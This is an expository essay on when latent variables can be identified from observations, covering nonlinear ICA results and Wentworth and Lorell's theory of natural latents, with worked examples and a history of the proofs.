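Suppose the discs come in three numbered batches. In batch 1, size and brightness both have variance 1. In batch 2 the variance of size is 4, and in batch 3 the variance of brightness is 4. Batch 1 alone leaves every rotation possible. But in batch 2 the cloud is stretched along the size axis, and w₁ and w₂ have a correlation of −0.6, so a model that requires independent latent variables in every batch cannot use them.

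This rules out the rotation, but f could also distort the variables in more complicated ways. The general argument is easiest to follow without noise:

1. The probability density of an image in a given batch is the density of its latent variables in that batch, multiplied by a factor for how much f stretches or compresses space at that point. Since f is the same in every batch, so is this factor.
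2. Dividing the image's density in batch 2 by its density in batch 1 cancels the factor. The brightness terms also cancel, because brightness has the same distribution in both batches. This leaves ln(p(x | batch 2) / p(x | batch 1)) = (3/8)z₁² − ln 2.
3. The learner can estimate the ratio without knowing f, by comparing how common similar images are in the two batches. Discs of average size are half as common in batch 2, and discs two standard deviations from the average are about 2.2 times as common. Batch 3 gives z₂² in the same way.
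4. The learner does not know the true variances, so it cannot use the formula directly. But any rival model that fits all three batches must give the same ratios. Its squared latent variables must therefore be weighted sums of the true ones, plus constants.
5. If f is smooth enough, the weighted sums cannot really mix the variables. Each of the rival's latent variables then depends on only one of the true ones.

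With n latent variables whose distributions each have k adjustable parameters, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u across which the parameters change in sufficiently different ways. Here n is 2 and k is 1, so three batches are enough.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, turn the same idea into a classification task. They train a network to tell real pairs of x and u from pairs with u shuffled. The best possible classifier has to learn how much more common each observation is under one value of u than under another, which is the ratio in the third step.

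The image already determines the size of each disc, so the batch number gives the learner no new information about any particular disc's size. The batch number does provide evidence about which variables change separately. Interventions and multiple views of the same scene can also provide such evidence.

Even when the theorem applies, some ambiguities remain:

| Ambiguity | Example with the discs | When it remains |
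|---|---|---|
| Order | Either coordinate could be the one for size | Always |
| Scale, direction and stretching of each variable | Size could run from large to small, or be on an uneven scale | Always |
| Linear mixing | The coordinates could still be w₁ and w₂ | In special cases, such as normal variables whose averages change between batches but whose variances do not |
| Values on a particular occasion | A blurred image could fit several sizes | When the observations are noisy |

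The third ambiguity arises because a round cloud stays round when it is moved, so a rotated model still fits every batch. In the fourth, the learner may have the correct model but still be unable to determine the variable, as with factor scores.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each. The recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that it doesn't tell practitioners how many observations they need. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew a claim that their result covers discrete observations after finding an error in the proof, so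 the guarantee does not apply to the learner with four symbols.

More recent work needs fewer conditions if the latent variables change continuously over time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, consider variables that follow the same laws of motion in two environments but receive random jolts of different strengths. If the variance of the jolts changes by a different ratio for each variable, two environments are enough to identify the variables up to order, scale and possibly a constant shift. Intuitively, even a nonlinear f is almost linear over a very short time, and only one set of directions makes the jolts independent in both environments. The result still assumes that f is invertible, so it does not cover a sensor that loses information.

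### What classifiers learn about variables without labels

A network trained to classify images usually receives labels only for the class. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training on these labels is enough to recover the other latent variables up to a linear transformation. The class label plays the role of u.

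In their model, the latent variables of each image form a point on a sphere. Each class has a centre, and its images scatter evenly around that centre in every direction. Different points always generate different images. The class centres must vary enough, which requires at least d + 1 classes for d latent variables. Under these conditions, if a network minimises cross-entropy, the standard training objective for classifiers, its features just before the final classification step are a linear function of the true latent variables. Each feature may still mix several variables, but a weighted sum of features can recover each variable.

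In simulations with five latent variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the features accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the true variables. This fell to 82.1% with 20 latent variables, and to 65.5% with five latent variables when the images in each class were very tightly clustered. The simulated images always came from an invertible function, so they still determined the latent variables. The lower scores therefore reflect difficulties in learning, not missing information.

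Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks on standard benchmarks from the disentanglement literature. In one of these, Shapes3D, the network learned only to recognise the category of an object. They then used labels to fit a linear decoder for other variables, and compared decoding from the network's features with decoding directly from the pixels:

| Variable | Correlation when decoded from pixels | Correlation when decoded from features |
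|---|---|---|
| Object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.93 |

The network computes its features from the pixels, so the features cannot contain more information about the viewing angle than the pixels do. The 0.04 means only that a weighted sum of pixels recovers the angle poorly. These results do not confirm that the theorem's conditions hold, and real images may not meet them. Reizinger and colleagues note that an object's orientation, for example, does not fit their spherical model.

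### What labels can recover

Labels help separate the two kinds of failure. Suppose a learner represents discs by w₁ and w₂, which mix size with brightness. A researcher who knows the true sizes of some discs only has to find two weights to decode size, and without noise, two suitable labelled discs are enough. This works because w₁ and w₂ together contain the information about size.

Now suppose the learner's sensor records only w₁. The learner then cannot distinguish discs that have the same w₁ but different w₂. Its best prediction of size is w₁/√2, which accounts for half of the variance, and more labelled discs would not improve it. In the two-region example, one label for each of the four symbols is enough to decode L perfectly, but with sensor B, no number of labels would help.

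Both failures can occur in the same data. The images in dSprites, one of the data sets that Locatello and colleagues used, show squares, ellipses and hearts at various positions and angles. A network may mix up horizontal and vertical position, even though the image determines both. But a square turned by 90 degrees gives the same image, so the image doesn't determine its full orientation. Either problem could cause a low disentanglement score.

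Decoding with labels is possible in principle whenever the observations determine the variable, but it may not be practical. Public-key encryption is an extreme case. The ciphertext and the public key together determine the message, and anyone can use the key to produce as many labelled examples as they like. Even with those examples, there is no known practical way to decode a well-encrypted message.

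### Does an entangled learner lack the concept?

One could object that this distinction makes little difference to the learner. If it represents discs by w₁ and w₂ and changes one coordinate at a time, it cannot make a disc larger without also changing its brightness, and it may struggle to notice a simple rule that depends only on size. By ordinary standards it lacks the concept of size, just as the learner that receives only w₁ does.

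This is a reasonable way to use the word "concept", but calling both failures a lack of the concept hides the fact that the two learners need different remedies. The learner with both coordinates can keep its sensor and acquire the concept from a few labels or from batches in which size varies separately. The learner with only w₁ needs a different sensor.

The entangled learner also does not fit neatly among cases of simply failing to learn a determined variable. If it receives only images from a single batch and has no other reason to prefer one model, longer training or greater capacity would not lead it to choose size over w₁. Its observations determine the size of every disc but do not indicate that size is one of the variables to look for.

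Requiring a separate coordinate is also too strict a test for having a concept. If later layers of a network compute (w₁ − w₂)/√2 whenever they need the size of a disc, the network is using the concept of size even though no single coordinate represents it. A learner with separate coordinates for size and brightness would have none for w₁. The missing coordinate is a defect for size but not for w₁ only if something besides the distribution of images favours size. For example, size might vary separately between batches or meet the conditions for a natural latent.

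## What makes a latent variable natural, and relative to which observables?

The images in a single batch give a learner no reason to prefer a disc's size to a mixture of size and brightness. Suppose instead that the learner receives two photographs of each disc under separate lighting, so that its brightness in one is unrelated to its brightness in the other. Size is then all that the photographs have in common. Either photograph alone determines the size, and once the size is known, the first photograph contains no further information about the second. The second photograph does not determine the mixture w₁ calculated from the first, and someone who knows w₁ can still learn more about the second photograph from the first.

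Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it has both of these properties.

### Two agents who make the same predictions

Their starting point is a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have very different internal structures. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, and make three assumptions:

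- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide some part of the world into two observables, X1 and X2.
- They assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2, although they may disagree about the rest of the world.
- Each has a latent variable that accounts for all of the dependence between X1 and X2.

When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses? If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can in principle work out the value of hers.

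The answer depends on two conditions. A latent Z satisfies *mediation* if X1 and X2 are independent given Z:

P(x1, x2 | z) = P(x1 | z) P(x2 | z)

The mediation error is I(X1;X2|Z), the number of bits that the observables still share given Z. When the observables are many rolls of a die with unknown bias Z, the error is zero because the rolls are independent given Z.

Z satisfies *redundancy* if each observable alone determines it, so that the redundancy errors, H(Z|X1) and H(Z|X2), are both zero. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which someone could work out from any one of many small patches. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions, and an approximate natural latent satisfies them with small errors.

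In the two-region example, where X1 = (L, N1) and X2 = (L, N2), only L (or a relabelling of it) has no errors:

| Latent | Bits the regions still share | Uncertainty given X1 | Uncertainty given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| N1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All of X1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L, N1 and N2 together | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A constant contains too little information to mediate. The whole of X1 mediates, but it includes a detail that is missing from X2.

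### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same observables, a mediator M and a redundant variable R. It states that M determines R. For two observables, the argument has three steps:

1. Fix the value of M. X1 and X2 are now independent, so X1 provides no information about anything that someone could calculate from X2.
2. R is one of the things that someone could calculate from X2, so X1 provides no information about R.
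3. But X1 determines R. A variable can both determine R and provide no information about it only if there was no uncertainty about R to begin with. R therefore has a single possible value for each value of M.

The theorem also holds approximately, because the errors simply add up. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Because it is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant variable, because it mediates, and is therefore the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they can differ only in the labels of their values. In the two-region example, the pairs (L, N1) and (L, N2) are both mediators, and both determine L. The only redundant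 variables are L, relabellings of L, and constants.

### When Alice can guarantee a translation

Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice's latent mediates but is not natural, some permissible choice of Bob's latent does not determine it.

The proof relies on two unhelpful latents that Bob is free to choose, X1 itself and X2 itself. X1 mediates trivially, since someone who already knows X1 has nothing more to learn about it from X2, and the same holds for X2 with the roles swapped. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, then X1 and X2 each determine it, which is redundancy. The proof also needs the assumption that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of every latent but is not a useful concept.

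The theorem guarantees recovery in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the whole of X1, Alice can recover L from it, but Bob can't recover N1 from Alice's latent. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob's model represents L separately. Like the learner that represents discs by w₁ and w₂, he might store X1 as the two bits N1 and L XOR N1. A translation exists, but someone still has to find it, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge for words, where speakers have to work out which natural latent a word refers to.

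They also suggest that many different minds will tend to use natural latents. A system that has to predict X2 from X1 through a narrow channel has a reason to send only the smallest mediator. A system that must not rely on any single input has a reason to track what all its inputs have in common. These reasons are plausible, but the theorems do not prove that any learner will find a natural latent. They show only that any mediator a learner does have contains the natural latent's information.

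### How natural is the bias of a coin?

Carol's coin, with two batches of 1,000 flips, shows how large the errors can be. The coin's bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem therefore implies that the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. This bound can be halved to 0.058 bits because only one of the two redundancy conditions has any error. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits.

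But neither variable is close to being a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and the median shows only that both are above 500. The bias has the opposite problem. Like a factor score, it is continuous, so no finite batch comes close to determining its exact value, and the uncertainty in bits is unlimited. A compromise is to divide the possible shares of heads into ten equal bands and record which band the first batch falls in:

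| Latent | Bits the batches still share | Uncertainty given batch 1 | Uncertainty given batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of batch 1 | 2.94 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Band of batch 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Exact bias | 0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Narrower bands would mediate better, but the two batches would agree on the band less often. Approximate naturalness is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that a variable is approximately natural means little without the variable's errors and the amount of information the observables share.

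### When does a natural latent exist?

An exact natural latent exists exactly when some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given the value of that shared function. Wentworth and Lorell call the equality a deterministic constraint between the observables. The independence requirement comes from mediation.

We can see this in the joint probabilities for the two-region example:

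| | X2 = (0, 0) | X2 = (0, 1) | X2 = (1, 0) | X2 = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = (0, 0)** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = (0, 1)** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = (1, 0)** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = (1, 1)** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The table has two blocks, and L is the label of the block. The zeros outside the blocks make L redundant, because either region is enough to identify the block. The even spread within each block makes L a mediator.

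Exact natural latents are fragile because they need those zeros. Suppose the second region records L wrongly one time in a hundred. Every combination of X1 and X2 is now possible, so the only function of X1 that always equals a function of X2 is a constant, and a constant doesn't mediate. No exact natural latent remains, but the first region's copy of L is still a very good approximate one, because it mediates exactly and the second region leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it.

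Some observables have no good natural latent. For example, two fair bits that differ 11% of the time share half a bit of information. A constant latent has a mediation error of half a bit. A copy of the first bit has no mediation error, but the second bit leaves half a bit of uncertainty about it. No other function of the two bits has a lower total error. The information theorists Peter Gács and János Körner showed in 1973 that two variables can share a lot of information without having any function in common. Mutual information between two parts of the world is therefore not enough to show that there is a concept for different minds to agree on.

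### A weaker kind of redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker condition, under which the observables need not determine the latent. Each observable only has to make the other uninformative about it:

I(Z;X2|X1) ≤ ε  and  I(Z;X1|X2) ≤ ε

They call a latent that satisfies this condition and mediation a *stochastic* natural latent, and one that satisfies the stricter condition a *deterministic* natural latent. A reader's comment on one of their posts gives the example of a bathroom where the mirror fogs up and people get goosebumps below a certain temperature. Given the temperature, the mirror and the goosebumps provide no information about each other. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin. But neither observation reveals whether it is 12 or 14 degrees, so temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic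 one. The deterministic latent in this example is whether the temperature is below the threshold.

The weaker condition also suits the coin's bias better. Seeing one batch after the other adds about half a bit of information about the bias, so each redundancy error is 0.5 bits instead of unlimited. The total error is 1.0 bits, compared with 1.44 for the ten bands.

However, the weaker condition gives a weaker guarantee. In an earlier paper based on it, Wentworth and Lorell could show only that Alice's latent is a *stochastic* function of Bob's. Someone who knows Bob's latent can then learn nothing more about Alice's from the observables, but may still not know its value. For example, if Alice's latent is L together with the result of a private coin flip, it satisfies the weaker condition, but Bob's model contains no information about the flip's result. The post *(Approximately) Deterministic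 Natural Latents* introduced the stricter version, which excludes such additions.

### Does a stochastic natural latent imply a deterministic one?

If a deterministic natural latent existed whenever a stochastic one did, researchers could use the deterministic theory without losing any cases. This is easy to show when there are no errors, because the joint probabilities must then form blocks like those in the table, and every stochastic natural latent consists of the block label plus irrelevant noise. Removing the noise leaves a deterministic natural latent. It is harder to show that when a stochastic natural latent has small errors, a deterministic one exists with comparably small errors.

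Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025, and in August they posted their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They first replaced the latent with a random draw from its distribution given X2, which makes one of the redundancy errors exactly zero. Then they took the best latent that was at least as good as the new one on every condition. Finally, they merged all values of that latent that implied the same distribution for X1 and showed that the result was deterministic.

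The first step relied on a lemma from another post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which stated that the random draw could increase the remaining redundancy error by a factor of at most 9. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to improve this bound and found after about 20 hours that the lemma was false. Its proof shrank all the errors towards zero and then used an approximation that is accurate when two probabilities are nearly equal. But the shrinking reduced both probabilities in the same proportion, so if one started at twice the other, it stayed at twice the other, and the approximation was not justified. Their first counterexample had a factor above 10, and later ones showed that the factor has no upper limit. Some of these used probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and Wentworth and Lorell had dismissed similar cases in their own tests as rounding errors.

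Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof. At one point they thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The flaw did not affect the theorems about Alice and Bob, which use the deterministic definition throughout. But without the proof, they could no longer be sure that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

The evidence still supported the claim. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) searched numerically for cases in which the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. When each observable had two values, the largest total error they found for the deterministic latent was about 1.82 times that of the stochastic one. They found no reliable higher ratio with three values, but had no promising way to prove a general limit.

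On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, which he produced with the help of large language models. For any two observables with finitely many values, the proof shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean cannot check that the formal statement means what its author intended, a concern one commenter raised. Another reader had already written a formal version of the conjecture, independently and without AI, and then connected the new proof to it.

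By late August no commenter had reported a flaw, and contributors had cut the factor from 1,771 to 698 and then to 96. One reader reported a Lean proof that extends the result to any number of observables, with a factor that depends on how many there are. Another formal proof showed that the factor cannot be below 1.948, slightly above the ratio that Harwood and Gillen had found. The claim therefore looks secure, but Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, and the proof has not yet given much insight into why the claim is true.

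A factor of 96 is also too large to be useful in many cases. For Carol's coin, it guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error below about 96 bits, even though a constant latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits. To guarantee a total error below 1 bit, the stochastic latent's total error would have to be about 0.01 bits or less.

A stronger version of the claim, in which the deterministic latent must also mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. Suppose X2 is a noisy copy of a fair bit X1, and a stochastic latent equals X1 one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates very slightly better than a constant, but any deterministic latent that mediates as well has at least 100 times the redundancy error of the stochastic one. The version that Lorell proved avoids this problem because it compares total errors, and a constant has almost the same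 total error as the stochastic latent.

### Natural over which observables?

Mediation and redundancy both refer to X1 and X2, so a statement that a variable is natural is incomplete until it names the observables. The bits L, N1 and N2 can be grouped in other ways, and each grouping has its own natural latent:

| X1 | X2 | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| (L, N1) | (L, N2) | L |
| (L, N1) | (N1, N2) | N1 |
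| L | N1 | Only a constant |

The three bits are the same in both rows, but N1 is a private detail of one region in the first row and the shared variable in the second.

The size of the observables matters too. If Carol compares two single flips instead of two batches, the bias still mediates, but one flip gives little information about it. After a single head, there is a 25% chance that the coin favours tails. The two flips share only 0.08 bits, so a constant is a natural latent to within 0.08 bits, and a concept of bias has almost nothing to explain. With two batches of 1,000 flips, a constant has an error of 3.9 bits, and a summary of the bias has a much smaller error.

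Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a die. They first treat each roll as a separate observable and note that any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias. This redundancy is weaker than the kind in their definition, which would require a single roll to determine the bias. Even with the weaker form, their error bound grows with the number of observables, so it is loose for 1,000 of them. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

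For a gas, distance also matters. Temperature mediates between distant chunks, but neighbouring chunks also share molecular details near their common boundary. The observables can be the same system at two different times. Suppose a fly is in one of two rooms with a closed door between them. After an hour, its position within the room is unpredictable, but it is still in the same room, so the room is a natural latent between its position now and its position in an hour. Over a tenth of a second, its exact position would persist as well. If someone opens the door during the hour, the fly may not stay in the same room.

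Adding an observable can remove a natural latent. In a discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math*, a reader describes three boxes of doughnuts. All three have the same ratio of large to small doughnuts, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The size ratio does not mediate between all three boxes, because the first two also share a flavour ratio. The two ratios together would mediate, but the flavour ratio of the first two boxes cannot be inferred from the third. There is therefore no natural latent over all three boxes, even though they share a size ratio.

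Another reader suggests treating size and flavour as separate observables, which would make the size ratio natural over the three sets of sizes. But he recognises that this makes the theory too permissive. If researchers can divide the observables however they like, they can probably find a natural latent for almost any collection of things, including car tyres, trees and philosophy papers.

One answer is that the world restricts the choice of division. One comment in the discussion attributes most of the division to locality in space and time, since any agent's senses and limbs are in particular places at particular times. Locality makes some divisions more reasonable than others, but it does not determine how large the chunks should be, and chunk size made the difference for Carol's coin. The theorems require only that Alice and Bob agree on a division. Given the division and the probabilities,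 whether a variable is natural is a matter of fact and does not depend on what a particular learner can sense.

### What if the agents only nearly agree?

Naturalness also depends on the joint distribution of the observables. The theorems allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same distribution.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. A channel takes in a string of a million random bits, X1, and puts out a million bits, X2. If the channel works, X2 is identical to X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and unrelated to X1. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to its working.

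The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average number of bits of evidence that an observation provides for the first over the second when the first is correct. Here it is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits in each string. But Alice's natural latent is the whole input, since both ends of a working channel contain it, while Bob's is a constant, since the ends of a broken channel have nothing in common. Alice's latent therefore contains a million bits of information about the channel and Bob's contains none, even though each is natural for its owner to within about a billionth of a bit. We can make this mismatch as extreme as we like by using longer strings and smaller probabilities.

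Several readers of the post doubted that this is a defect. A small amount of evidence can justify a large change in concepts, as when a short scientific paper settles a dispute between two theories. Others thought a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for the working and the broken channel and assign a probability to each, instead of forming one latent for the mixture. The example also depends on a disagreement that a single use of the channel would resolve, because a million matching bits would easily overcome Bob's initial doubt.

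These replies make the counterexample less worrying, but they do not supply the missing theorem. The post considers three ways to find one. One is to measure closeness differently, since Alice and Bob expect almost entirely different outcomes and hardly count as close in any ordinary sense. Another is to judge naturalness by a single true distribution instead of each agent's own, although neither agent can observe that distribution directly.

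The third is to require a particular natural latent, which the agent constructs by redrawing each observable at random given the others. For the channel, Alice's and Bob's versions still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the strings. A later addition to the post proves a general limit on disagreement about what values imply. The limit grows with the number of observables, so it is more useful for two large chunks than for a thousand small ones. It also does not restore the original guarantee, because agents who agree on what each value implies can still disagree completely about which values to expect.

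## Can a variable be natural and still be hidden from a learner?

A variable can be natural and still be hidden from a learner, but only if the learner's observations S differ from the reference observables X1 and X2, over which the variable is natural. A deterministic natural latent is redundant, so each reference observable determines it, and a learner that saw either one in full would determine it too. "Natural but undetermined" therefore makes sense only if we judge naturalness over X1 and X2 and determination over S.

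Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require only that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, although the word "observables" suggests that both agents see them. For example, a physicist can have well-founded probabilities for the molecular states of two chunks of gas without measuring either chunk.

### How much of a region must a learner see?

A short inequality connects the two sets. It follows directly from the definition of conditional entropy and is not a separate theorem about natural latents. For a latent L and either region Xi,

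H(L|S) ≤ H(L|Xi) + H(Xi|S)

The derivation has three steps:

1. The uncertainty about L alone cannot exceed the uncertainty about L and Xi together, so H(L|S) ≤ H(L,Xi|S).
2. The joint uncertainty is the uncertainty about Xi plus whatever remains about L once Xi is known, so H(L,Xi|S) = H(Xi|S) + H(L|Xi,S).
3. Knowing S as well as Xi cannot increase the uncertainty about L, so H(L|Xi,S) ≤ H(L|Xi).

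On the right-hand side, H(L|Xi) is the redundancy error, which does not depend on the learner, and H(Xi|S) is the learner's remaining uncertainty about region Xi. If L is exactly redundant, a learner that can reconstruct either region can also determine L, so L is hidden only from a learner that can reconstruct neither. For example, a learner that is 1 bit short of determining L must be at least 1 bit short of reconstructing each of X1 and X2.

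However, a learner can observe both regions poorly and still determine the latent. In the two-region example, sensors A, B and C each leave 1 bit of uncertainty about X1 and at least 1 bit about X2, but sensor A reads L itself and so determines it.

The bound can also be very loose, because nobody reconstructs a whole region in practice. For example, a thermometer determines the temperature of a chunk of gas but almost none of its molecular detail. We can fix this by replacing Xi in the inequality with any summary of the region that still nearly determines L.

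Carol's coin shows how much this can help. Let L be whether heads or tails came up more often in her first batch, and suppose a learner sees all but three of the 1,000 flips in the second. The three missing flips leave about 2.2 bits of uncertainty about the second batch, so the original bound is useless for L, which has only 1 bit of entropy. But three flips rarely change the majority, so if we use the second batch's majority as the summary, the bound falls to about 0.13 bits.

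### Why learners with different senses can agree

Suppose one learner sees only region 1 and another sees only region 2, both perfectly. They have no observations in common, but both can determine L. Mediation makes L the largest redundant variable, so anything else both learners can determine is a function of L. The learner who sees only region 2 cannot check a claim about N1.

The learners can also have different kinds of sensors. The speed of sound in a gas of known composition depends almost entirely on temperature, and so does the pressure if the density is known. A learner that times echoes in one chunk and a learner that measures pressure in another can both work out the temperature.

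This prediction is about what learners could determine, which may be more than they learn. It also depends on the regions being large enough. A reader of one of Wentworth and Lorell's posts points out that no single atom in a dog encodes the fact that it belongs to a dog, because the same atom in the same state could belong to a cat or an elephant. If the reference observables are single atoms, H(L|Xi) is large, so even a perfect view of one atom doesn't guarantee that a learner can determine L. The observables have to be large chunks of the dog, or small chunks that contain its DNA.

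The prediction does not apply to a learner that observes no region well enough. Suppose a learner reads N1 from region 1 and N2 from region 2, but is still 1 bit short of reconstructing either region. Its readings are two independent streams of fair bits, so there is no dependence between them to explain. A model without L predicts these readings as well as any model can, so the learner has no reason to posit L.

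The same thing happens if the learner reads L XOR N1 and L XOR N2. L affects both readings, but all four combinations are equally likely, so the streams are still independent. If N1 and N2 were each 1 only 10% of the time, the two readings would agree 82% of the time and share about 0.32 bits of information. The learner would have evidence of a common cause, and on average the two readings would leave about 0.26 bits of uncertainty about L.

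### A natural latent with an unseen coin attached

Under the weaker, stochastic definition, a latent can be natural over X1 and X2 and remain undetermined even for a learner that sees both regions perfectly. The earlier example of L together with a private coin flip is a case of this. Call the flip R, suppose that it is fair, independent of L, N1 and N2, and leaves no trace in either region, and let Z be the pair (L, R). Z satisfies the definition exactly:

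- Given L and R, the two regions are independent, so I(X1;X2|Z) = 0.
- Someone who knows X1 already knows L and is uncertain only about N2. Learning R does not help, so I(Z;X2|X1) = 0.
- The same holds with the regions swapped, so I(Z;X1|X2) = 0.

But H(Z|X1,X2) is 1 bit, because neither region contains any information about R.

A learner that lacks R is missing nothing about these two regions. But if two other regions each contained a copy of R, then R would be a deterministic natural latent over those regions, and a learner that observed only X1 and X2 could not determine it. Similarly, a learner cannot distinguish 12 degrees from 14 using the foggy mirror and the goosebumps, but could with two thermometers.

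Anyone claiming that a natural variable is hidden should therefore use the deterministic definition, which excludes Z. Otherwise they could attach an unseen coin to an ordinary natural latent and present the result as a natural variable that no learner can determine.

### Soto and Wentworth on pressure

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many kinds of mind will converge on similar concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto published *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a conversation with Wentworth.

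Soto suggested that pressure is useful only to those who care about large-scale patterns in a gas, and not to someone who cares about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary for that person. Because the gas is chaotic, earlier measurements predict the particle's later position no better than those three quantities do, unless the measurements are extremely precise.

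Soto objected that pressure reveals almost nothing about where the particle is. Pressure and the particle's position each divide the possible states of the gas into groups, but the two divisions are unrelated. Wentworth answered that an agent cannot freely choose which division to track, because its observations determine which states it can tell apart. It can only choose what further information to discard.

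Soto concluded from this that natural abstractions depend on the observer. If an abstraction summarises what an agent can distinguish, an agent with different receptors will distinguish different states and may need different summaries. An agent cannot track something its observations do not determine, even if it wants to. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

Wentworth and Soto could agree because their claims concern different sets of variables. Wentworth's original point was about the reference observables, which are the gas at two times, and Soto's conclusion was about summaries of S. Pressure can be natural over the gas at two times even if a particular agent's observations don't determine it.

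The two sets are not entirely separate, because the claim about the gas assumes limited precision. In a deterministic and reversible world, the exact state of the gas at one time determines its exact state at any other. If X1 and X2 were the exact states at two times, the natural latent would be the whole microscopic state, and pressure would be only a small part of it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that uncertainty arises even in a deterministic world because many states of a system produce the same observations. In his example of billiard balls, each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's path. At that rate, an error of one nanometre would grow to almost 7 centimetres, more than the width of a ball, after 26 collisions. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only ten collisions. The variables that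 are natural over long periods therefore depend on the observer's precision, but so weakly that all realistic observers should agree on them.

### Can intelligence make up for missing senses?

Soto's practical concern was that an AI system's concepts might change to suit its goals. If the system developed goals about patterns of molecules that people do not track, researchers who looked inside it might not understand its concepts.

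Wentworth replied that some goals encourage general intelligence, because an agent may not know until later what it will need to do. He compared this to a game whose players learn only late in the game what counts as winning. Until then, they benefit from gathering information and resources and building general-purpose tools. An agent suited to such a game would learn many natural abstractions and could acquire others as needed. Wentworth thinks humans are like this. They do not track every natural abstraction, but he claims they could pick up basically any of them.

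Soto interpreted this as a claim about instruments. Humans cannot see infrared, but they can build thermal cameras and develop concepts for infrared patterns almost as if they saw them directly. Two agents that keep extending their senses this way should end up with similar concepts, even if they began with different receptors and goals. Wentworth accepted this reading. Soto found the expectation reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

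*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a broader objection to the hypothesis. It argues that, for any concept, someone could choose a system's sensors, constraints or goals so that the system fails to form that concept. Adding exceptions for all of these would bring the hypothesis close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts. A reply in the comments argues that systems with different sensors can still converge on the same concepts, but need greater capabilities. Humans cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all four became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

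### What an instrument needs in order to work

However intelligent an agent is, an instrument can help it only if the variable affects the instrument in a way the agent can already sense. In a thermal camera, infrared radiation changes the state of a detector, which controls a screen that emits visible light. Someone who can only look at the painted container could rest a mercury thermometer against it and watch the mercury expand as heat passes through the wall.

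An agent can never tell apart two states that differ in Z if they would give it the same distribution of observations whatever it did, including building any instrument within its power. A learner that can only watch N1 and N2 is in this position. If it could install a device that copied L onto N1, a single reading of N1 would determine L.

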